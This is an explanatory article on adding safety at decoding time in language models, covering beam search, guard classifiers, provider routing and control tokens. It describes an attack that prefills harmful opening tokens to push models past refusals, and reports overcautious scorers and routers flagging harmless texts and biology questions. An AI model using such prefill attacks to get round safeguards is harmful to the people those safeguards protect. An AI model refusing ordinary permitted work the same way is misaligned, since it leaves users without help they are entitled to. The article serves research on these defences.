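# Safer decoding at inference: risk labels, special tokens and filtered beam search in language models

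## Where can safety be added while a language model is writing?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers first train it on a large amount of ordinary writing, then usually train it further to decline dangerous requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This second stage, called safety training or "alignment", works well on plain requests but less well on disguised ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to add safety while the finished model is writing. At each step, the model gives a probability to each possible next word, and a procedure chooses among them. That procedure can take safety into account, often without any change to the model.

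### From probabilities to text

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives a size of 32,000 for Meta's first Llama models. From the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

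p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a user asks the way to the station and the reply can start with only three tokens, "Take", "Walk" and "Ask", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An operator can forbid a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its exponential, and therefore its probability, zero. Many safety methods similarly raise, lower or delete entries in the list before a token is chosen.

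Decoding turns these next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, here "Take". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Walk" comes up about one time in four. Operators usually adjust the probabilities before sampling. They may divide all the logits by a constant called the temperature, where a value below 1 favours the likely tokens and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. They may also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach some total, such as 0.95.

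Beam search holds on to several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token, multiplies the probabilities along the way, and keeps the k most probable results. With k = 2, the beam in the example holds "Take" and "Walk" after the first step and drops "Ask". Suppose the model then offers four continuations of "Take" and two of "Walk":

| Partial text | Calculation | Probability | Kept |
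|---|---|---|---|
| Walk north | 0.24 × 0.90 | 0.216 | yes |
| Take the | 0.67 × 0.30 | 0.201 | yes |
| Take a | 0.67 × 0.28 | 0.188 | no |
| Take any | 0.67 × 0.22 | 0.147 | no |
| Take Line | 0.67 × 0.20 | 0.134 | no |
| Walk along | 0.24 × 0.10 | 0.024 | no |

Greedy decoding would have chosen "Take" and missed the more likely pair. Beam search can also help with safety because it keeps several partial texts at every step. If a system can tell which of them are heading towards harm, it can drop those and continue with the others. Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam) works this way.

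According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and sampling with temperature and top-p was the norm. Beam search looks for highly probable text, and the most probable text tends to be dull and repetitive. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, illustrate the reason with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet no one would expect to see it. A safety method that depends on beam search therefore requires an operator to change how the product writes in general, which is a drawback even if the safety part works perfectly.

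### Refusals, and how researchers count them

A refusal is a response that declines a request, and over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured it by giving a model 330 harmful instructions and using GPT-4 as an LLM judge to decide which answers were harmful. The paper uses "ASR" only for tests under attack and calls the same share the "harmfulness rate" when the requests are undisguised. Neither an ASR nor an over-refusal rate means much alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero.

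### Why the first few words matter so much

The 2024 study is best known for its findings on how a response opens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had safety training, began its responses to 96.1% of the 330 instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made that version begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. It had not been taught to refuse, but it had learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that beginning continues.

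Safety-trained models also tend to continue a harmful answer once it has been started for them. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of such an answer, the models' attack success rate (ASR) climbed from near zero to over 50%. The researchers also compared the trained and untrained versions token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and low afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. Safety training of this kind is "shallow" in that it mostly changes how a response starts.

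This happens partly because of the training data. The examples contain whole refusals, but Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also seldom produces a harmful opening during training, so it is seldom penalized for continuing one.

A second explanation is that training raises the logit of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p may be 0.05, which makes this factor 0.95. In the middle of a stock apology, p may be 0.98, which leaves a factor of only 0.02. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this effect for an idealised case in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the original model gives the later tokens a probability above 1 − ε, the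 gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions, which drives the training, stays below C√(2ε) for some constant C. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the expected token rises sharply after the first few positions. They defend values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, but 0.5 is far from certainty. The measurements therefore fit the direction of the predicted effect, but its size in real training is less clear.

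The weakness persisted in models released after 2024. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in a range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. Newer training methods affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Its method raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, also reports a divergence that stays high throughout the response. The shallowness therefore seems to result from the usual training methods rather than being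 inherent to language models.

A small change to the first few tokens can determine the whole response, so decoding methods can use it to improve safety. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that two methods from 2024 did this, with SafeDecoding guarding the first two tokens and MOGU the first five. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write an explicit decision, comply or refuse, before each reply. When they forced the decision to "refuse", the reply that followed was safe in every case, even before training. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers in 90.4% of cases on average across five sets of multi-turn attacks, up from 59.9%, but its over-refusal rate on one standard test rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

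### A label, a token and a rule

That decision line is a small example of a scheme that many inference-time methods share. A classifier, or the model itself, judges some text to be unsafe, and this judgement is the risk label. A token carries the label into or out of the model. A decoding rule then acts on the label, for example by steering the model towards a refusal or by switching to a different candidate continuation.

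The token is often a special token, a vocabulary item that carries a signal to or from the model rather than ordinary text. Chat systems already use special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends, where the assistant's begins and where the text ends. An operator can insert a special token to select a behaviour, which makes it a control token. Because a special token has a logit and a probability like any other token, the system can also read the probability that the model gives it at some point, without ever printing it. SafeBeam uses this second method. Developers place a special token, the harmfulness tag, inside unsafe training text, and the system later uses the tag's predicted probability as a signal of risk.

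Some methods skip the token and pass a number directly from the label to the rule. The bigger difference between methods is which text they label.

Some methods label the **training text** before anyone uses the system. SafeBeam's tags are one example, and the dataset behind *SAFFRON-1* is another. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) built it by running a guard model (a separate model that classifies requests or responses as safe or unsafe) over a public collection of conversations, scoring each text again after every token. They used the resulting 4 million token-level scores to train a small model that rates all possible next tokens in a single pass. The computationally heavy judging is finished before deployment, but the guard model's mistakes remain in the scores. Ma and colleagues raise this problem about training on a judge's verdicts in general, and they found that judges disagree with one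 another on a substantial fraction of individual samples.

A system can label the user's request for risk before the model starts its answer. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) have the model score each request from 0 to 10 for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. The overall risk is the severity score or, if it is higher, the average of the severity score and the mean of the two highest other scores. For example, a request with a severity of 4 and other scores of 8, 6 and 2 has an overall risk of (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5. Because this is above the threshold of 5, the system sets the influence of a small safety model to 0.9 instead of the 0.1 it uses below the threshold.

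The same system also compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every step of the response and brings in the safety model only when their disagreement has built up. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a related signal, which is how often a large model and a small, safer one agree over a run of tokens. Zhang and colleagues insert the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier on that state distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy.

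Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest why it matters where a safety label is added. The internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the request and separated as the response grew longer. Labeling the request happens early and takes little computation, but the label therefore rests on weaker evidence, which disguised requests exploit. A label on the partial response uses more evidence, but the system must check repeatedly and may write some harmful text before detecting it.

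### What each approach requires

Retraining requires the model's weights, suitable data and a lot of computing power, and developers usually have to repeat it for each new model. Its advantage is that the retrained model needs no extra components to run.

Safety can also be added by filtering the finished answer. A guard model reads the text and blocks it or lets it through, so the operator needs no access to the inside of the writing model. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-Guard-4-12B, a guard model from Meta, a request together with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it flagged between 91% and 95% of cases on four test sets. But they object that if the filter runs only after the full answer is written, a service that displays text as it is generated may already have shown the harmful part.

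Changing the decoding falls between the two. The weights can often stay as they are, but the operator needs the next-token probabilities at every step. A method like Zhang and colleagues' classifier also needs the model's internal states, and methods that combine two models need them to share a vocabulary. The categories overlap, since SafeBeam requires both special training and special decoding.

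Checking a text while it is being written can work less well than judging complete answers afterwards. Qiu and colleagues compared beam search, with a guard model scoring the partial texts, against writing several complete answers and keeping the one that scores best. With the same amount of computation, choosing among complete answers gave an attack success rate (ASR) of around 0.5, and beam search around 0.7. Doubling the number of continuations that beam search explored lowered its ASR from 0.78 to 0.56 but took 2.6 times as much computation. The comparison used only a tenth of a 330-item test set and answers of at most 32 tokens, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The underlying problem is general, though, because every check on a partial text takes computation and a search makes many of them. Qiu and colleagues try to reduce that computation with their own model, which rates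 all next tokens at once.

Who can use these methods also depends on access to the model's decoding. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change it, but customers of a closed model mostly cannot. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies were increasingly withholding next-token probabilities, partly for security, and some have since restricted simpler controls too. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p setting, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. On Claude Haiku 5.5, supplying the opening words of a response can also return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which blocks the simplest form of the harmful openings described above. The provider keeps full control over decoding, and the same notes distinguish refusals that arrive before any output from refusals that stop a response partway through.

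## How does a system decide that a text is risky?

To build a classifier that assigns risk labels, developers write down what counts as unsafe, collect correctly labeled examples, and train a model to label new text the same way. How much a mistake matters depends on the classifier's job. Developers lose or alter only one page among millions if it wrongly marks a web page in the training data as unsafe, but someone with a harmless question may get no answer if it wrongly marks a live request.

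### Scoring training text from 0 to 5

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built the classifier that supplies SafeBeam's labels. They began with written criteria for six scores:

| Score | Meaning | Examples from the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Suitable for all audiences |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, casual mention of stressful topics |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults, mild medical advice without a disclaimer, indirect mention of politics or religion |
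| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes, brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Violent threats, instructions for illegal acts, disclosure of private data |

The scorer rates a text by its worst content and adds a short reason. In the paper's example, a call to overthrow a corrupt government scores a 4 for "illegal activity". The scale covers far more than a chatbot should refuse, since a passing mention of religion can score a 2.

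GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the criteria to a sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Maini and colleagues say the labelled sample had 10,000 texts. Their appendix lists a larger training mix of 30,000 FineWeb texts and 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two research datasets. They added the toxic texts because FineWeb is mostly clean.

To label text at the scale of a training corpus, the researchers used two other scorers. One is an embedding classifier. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for each of the six scores. The embedding model, gte-base-en-v1.5, is small (137 million parameters) and takes in 512 tokens at a time, so they cut longer texts into chunks and kept the highest score that any chunk received.

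Unsafe text is rare in FineWeb, so a classifier that gave every page a 0 would usually be right and would also be useless. The researchers corrected for this by giving unsafe examples more weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ), where wᵢ = λ if yᵢ > 0, and wᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = 0

Here yᵢ is the correct score for text i, and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to that score. They set λ to 100 for their larger embedding models, so one misjudged unsafe text counted as much as 100 equally misjudged safe ones. A high λ raises recall, the share of unsafe texts that the classifier finds, but tends to lower precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

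The other scorer is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, which received the same written criteria as GPT-4o-mini. The final score is the higher of the two scores, so a text counts as safe only if both scorers give it a 0.

| Scorer | Recall, texts scoring 1 or more | Recall, texts scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.4% | 52.3% |
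| Higher of the two | 95.4% | 74.8% |

If the two scorers' mistakes were unrelated, taking the higher score would have found 97.6% of the texts in the broader group and 84.8% of those scoring 3 or more. The actual share for the second group was lower, which suggests that the scorers often underrate the same seriously unsafe texts. Taking the higher score also gives more harmless pages a score above 0, which Maini and colleagues accepted because they wanted to keep unsafe text out of the safe set.

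These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, whose labels served as the correct answers. They also depend on the score at which a text counts as risky. Llama Guard flagged only 10.4% of the texts scoring 1 or more, but Meta did not design it to flag mild swearing. That is a less likely explanation for its result on texts scoring 3 or more, of which it flagged 26.5%.

### When the scorer sees danger everywhere

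Before settling on Qwen, the researchers tried several small language models on 128 random FineWeb texts. Meta's Llama models failed to produce the required output format about a quarter of the time, so the researchers began each answer for them. This fixed the format but kept the models from reasoning before they gave a score. The Llama models then often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

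One of those texts was an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, which joked about a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Llama gave a regional rainfall forecast a 3, partly for "financial advice". The smallest Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for "illegal activity".

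Maini and colleagues attribute the Llama scores to "over-alignment", meaning that safety training has made a model too quick to label text as risky. The loss of the reasoning step may also have contributed. Recall alone would not have exposed the problem, because Llama 3.1 8B found 78.2% of the texts scoring 3 or more, compared with 52.3% for Qwen.

### Guard models for live requests

Screening chatbot conversations with a classifier is an old idea. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to label both the user's messages and the bot's replies as safe or unsafe. After an unsafe label, the bot gave a stock apology or proposed one of 1,087 safe topics. The researchers warned that too many false flags would spoil the conversation.

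Current guard models usually distinguish several kinds of harm, but they classify text in different ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input with each request, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. It reasons before it answers. Reflection's Iris Content Guard learned its policy in training. It returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, without generating any text. By default, it flags a request if any score reaches 0.5.

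In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their model with other open models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests, including harmless ones from grey areas. They report the default results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives recall calculated from their F1 scores and the harmless requests wrongly flagged. Its last column shows recall after they adjusted each model to flag at most 5% of the harmless requests.

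| Model | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 11.6% | 91% | 78.6% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 17.4% | 70% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 29.3% | 86% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 5.9% | 50% | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 4.8% | 65% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 87% | 46.6% |

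Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe. The false-flag rate is 5.9% in loose mode and 29.3% in strict mode. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, does well by default but loses almost half its detections at the 5% limit on false flags. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold removes many correct flags along with the false ones. An operator who wants to adjust the threshold therefore needs a guard whose scores are well spread out.

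Reflection wrote both the test and the policy it trained Iris Content Guard to apply, which favours Iris. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris had an average F1 of 0.816 and Shieldstral 0.819. Iris led clearly, 0.941 to 0.874, only after Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, so part of its advantage comes from using the same definition of "harmful" as the remaining labels.

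### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

False-flag rates vary widely with the harmless requests used in the test. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged an average of 0.06% of queries across five ordinary datasets covering mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that Llama Guard was 98% accurate on harmless writing, reasoning and general-knowledge prompts, which means it falsely flagged about 2% of them.

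Guards wrongly flag harmless requests more often when the requests use alarming language. LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 9.05% of such prompts in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). In another test of harmless prompts, *Exstill* (2026) found rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and two Qwen3Guard models, against 9.8% for its own guard. The same gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged only 4.8% in Reflection's test, which used a different policy and different prompts. A false-flag rate is therefore of little use for predicting how a guard will behave in a product unless the test set is known.

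Individual words account for some of these errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text for a model to follow. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%, though the latter is only four prompts. Two other guards, ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged none.

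A guard can also avoid false flags by rarely flagging anything. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content, while others, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, mostly erred by missing unsafe content.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. *GLiGuard* (2026) gives examples of prompts that a benchmark wrongly labelled harmful, including one with the phrase "wipe out the competition" and a request for the personal data of the fictional hobbit Frodo Baggins. Other prompts were harmful only in the context of an earlier conversation, which a guard that judges each prompt separately does not have access to. Small differences between guards' scores on such tests therefore deserve little weight.

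### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate guard can be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a guard catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

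Only 95 of the 293 flagged requests, or 32%, are harmful. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-flag rate, then:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 100, the same guard's precision would fall below 5%. Lowering the false-flag rate f improves precision much more than raising the recall r. In the original example, perfect recall would raise precision to only 34%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 49%.

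Published precision figures can hide this effect. LR-GUARD had a precision of 99.03% on the over-refusal test, although it wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. Those two figures and its recall of 96.7% imply that about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%.

### What should follow a flag

If the system in the example refused every flagged request, it would turn away about two harmless users for each harmful request it stopped. That is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request does more than twice as much good as a wrongful refusal does harm. This is plainly the case for requests for help with a biological weapon, but may not be for requests for a rude joke. A milder response does less harm to the 198 harmless users, so it can make sense even when most flags are wrong.

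Some requests also have no clearly correct label. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5 system card that choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly for "dual-use" subjects such as biology, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its answers safe rather than to judge only the user's intent.

A system can respond mildly to a flag by running a second check. In the example, suppose a second guard with the same error rates examined only the 293 flagged requests. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first guard's, it would flag about 90 harmful requests and 4 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 32% to 96%, but the system would miss five more harmful requests. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two guards are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

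Anthropic uses this arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a classifier that needs little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Refusing that many requests would make the system unusable, but checking them again takes a manageable amount of compute. In a trial, the final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier system without the two stages had refused 0.38%.

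### What providers do

When OpenAI's systems flag a cybersecurity or biology request, OpenAI may run a further automated check while the user waits. The answer then continues, or the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. With GPT-5.6, users could instead retry on a faster, less capable model. Many risky-looking requests in a short time can also trigger checks on everything the account sends. These checks first covered OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its interface for developers (the API), and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds ChatGPT. In the API, OpenAI may hold back the text of an answer until a check finishes, which it calls a "lower-consequence intervention".

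Routing sends the request to a model that can do less damage. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a similar system. A flagged request about offensive hacking goes to Opus 4.8, and one about sensitive biology or the development of advanced language models goes to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers examine files and search results as well as messages, so text that the user never wrote can trigger them.

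Both companies also block some requests outright. Anthropic offers no substitute model when a user tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers receive a refusal that names the category of harm, and the request is retried on another model only if they have set one up. Anthropic charges for biology refusals that arrive before any output but not for cybersecurity ones. It says it charges where false flags are least common, which suggests that it has less confidence in its cybersecurity flags. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may also temporarily withdraw access from a user or a whole organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI concedes that legitimate security research may sometimes trigger this.

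Providers publish less about changing a model's instructions after a text is flagged. The closest example, from 2025, is in a secondary report, CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. It describes a monitor on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that detected dangerous prompts and instructed the models to withhold harmful advice.

Milder responses can still annoy people. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that when ChatGPT began moving emotionally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, many paying subscribers complained that they wanted the model they had chosen.

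A mild response also makes it easier for a provider to flag very broadly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out more exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic deliberately keeps as a "safety margin".

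## How does an inserted token switch a model to safer behaviour?

After a flag, the operator can insert a control token so that the same model writes a different kind of answer, instead of refusing or switching models. This works only if the token appeared many times in the training data, next to the kind of text the operator wants. Conditional training is the usual way to set this up.

### Learning both kinds of text and asking for one

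Developers first label each training example as safe or unsafe, usually with a classifier, and attach a token for that label to the text. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, but with the label token in its context, so it learns p(text | token) instead of p(text). At inference, the operator always supplies the "safe" token.

Suppose the training data holds 1,000 replies to a rude message, and a classifier has labelled 200 of them unsafe. An ideal model would learn these probabilities of replying with an insult:

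| Token before the reply | Replies in training | Replies with an insult | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 188 | 18.8% |
| Safe | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Unsafe | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Without a token, the probability of an insult is the weighted average of the probabilities with the safe and unsafe tokens: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. The safe token cannot lower the probability below 1%, because the classifier missed eight insults and the model learned them as safe replies. The model has also learned an unsafe token that makes it behave far worse than it otherwise would.

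Deleting the 200 unsafe replies would also lower the probability to 1%, without a token. But unsafe text also teaches a model vocabulary, facts and what hostile people write. Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that a chatbot trained only on clean data would be unprepared for offensive messages and might copy their language, since chatbots of that time often repeated what users wrote.

### From subject and style to safety

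The technique first served other purposes. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters whose "control codes" named the source of each text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. They needed no classifier, because the source was already known. The code c came first in every training sequence, so every later prediction depended on it:

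p(x | c) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's comments under the code for reviews. Keskar and colleagues could also use the model to estimate which part of the training data a finished text most resembled, because by Bayes' rule the probability of a code c given a text x, p(c | x), is proportional to p(x | c) p(c).

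A year later, Xu and colleagues used control tokens for safety in BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They used a classifier to label each reply in the training conversations, then added the matching token to the end of the text preceding that reply. They also tried tokens for styles such as calm, cheerful and hostile.

The tokens had a large effect in smaller models of 400 million parameters that were trained with them from the start. When these models replied to conversations from Reddit, a classifier flagged 16.1% of the replies without a token, 6.1% with the safe token, 3.8% with the calm token and 74.4% with the unsafe token.

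The calm token did not help in a test of how the model handled provocation. Human judges rated replies to 180 conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot say something offensive. They accepted 60.0% of the replies with the calm token and 62.2% with no token, a difference of four replies. The hostile token lowered acceptance to 21.1%.

### Tokens, banned words and filters on one chatbot

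The 2020 study is still useful because it compared several approaches on the full-size BlenderBot. Besides adding a safe token through fine-tuning, the researchers changed the beam search, which kept ten partial replies at each step, to block any continuation containing a word or phrase from a list of offensive language. A third approach used a classifier as a filter and changed the subject when the classifier raised a flag. The researchers also "baked in" this behaviour by replacing unsafe replies in the training data with changes of subject, so the finished chatbot needed no classifier.

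| Version of BlenderBot | Replies to Reddit flagged by a classifier | Acceptable replies under provocation | Raters who preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 55.0% | – |
| Safe token | 8.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Beam search with banned words | 7.9% or 9.1%, depending on the list | not tested | not tested |
| Classifier filter | not tested | 87.2% | 45% |
| Filter trained on provocations | not tested | 94.4% | 47% |
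| Baked-in changes of subject | 0.9% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Token for few gendered words | 5.3% | 55.6% | 50% |

For the last column, raters read one conversation with each of two chatbots and chose the one they would rather talk to at length. None of the differences from 50% is statistically significant, so the filters made BlenderBot much safer without making it noticeably duller. The best filter had an advantage because its training data came from the same kind of provocation as the test, but the ordinary filter still reached 87.2% without that advantage.

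Banning words achieved little because the chatbot could still be offensive using permitted words. This is a weakness of the list rather than of beam search, since a list only matches wording, while a classifier can assess the meaning of a whole reply.

Xu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the full-size chatbot with the safe token or the banned words, so the only measure of its quality is the word overlap between its replies and a real person's. The score was 0.185 with the token, 0.181 with either word list and 0.182 for the original chatbot. Normal conversation therefore seems to have suffered little, although word overlap is a crude measure of how engaging a chatbot is.

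The results for the gendered-word token hint at what human judges might have found. Xu and colleagues designed the token to reduce gender bias, but it also nearly halved the number of responses the classifier flagged. Raters found the chatbot exactly as engaging as before, but the token made almost no difference when people tried to provoke the chatbot.

### Does it help to start earlier?

The safe token may have done little for the full-size BlenderBot because it was added late, after the model had already learned from years of unlabelled Reddit conversations. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of timing by adding tokens during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text.

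Their method labels sentences rather than whole documents, which worked substantially better. A classifier gives each sentence xᵢ a score R(xᵢ), which for offensive language is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. The sentence gets the safe token if R(xᵢ) is at or above a threshold t, and the unsafe token otherwise. Training then maximises the log-probability of the whole sequence, with cᵢ standing for the token before sentence i:

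log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

The tokens are themselves part of this sequence, so the model also learns to predict whether a toxic sentence is about to follow.

The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier labelled the training sentences and scored the results, so the score would not reveal toxic text that the classifier misses. Another model then searched for prompts that would produce offensive text. After ten rounds, the model trained with conditional training still had a toxicity score up to ten times lower than one trained with ordinary pretraining, but its score was still rising with no sign of levelling off.

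Korbak and colleagues also compared conditional training with deleting the worst documents, for three goals: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal data and writing tidy Python code. Deletion was the best or second-best method for safety on every goal, but for personal data and code it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method. Conditional training mostly matched ordinary pretraining in ability, though its text was less varied and it solved fewer programming problems than the model trained on filtered code.

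Introducing the tokens earlier in pretraining worked much better. For personal data, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with the tokens present throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they were added halfway through, and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. This fits the weak result for BlenderBot, but all these models had only 124 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have.

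*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) varied the label by putting toxicity scores into the training text, either as numbers or as plain-language instructions. Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in its PaLM 2 model, and Korbak and colleagues report that this worked well with only a fraction of the data labelled. *Dolma* (2024) points out that Google published too little about the method for anyone to reproduce it.

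*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) went back to labelling text by its source, putting the web address before each document. It leaves the addresses out at the end of training so that the model also works without them. Supplying a suitable address at inference reduced harmful output. The paper does not examine how this interacts with later training, which nearly every commercial chatbot goes through.

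### Three answers to every prompt

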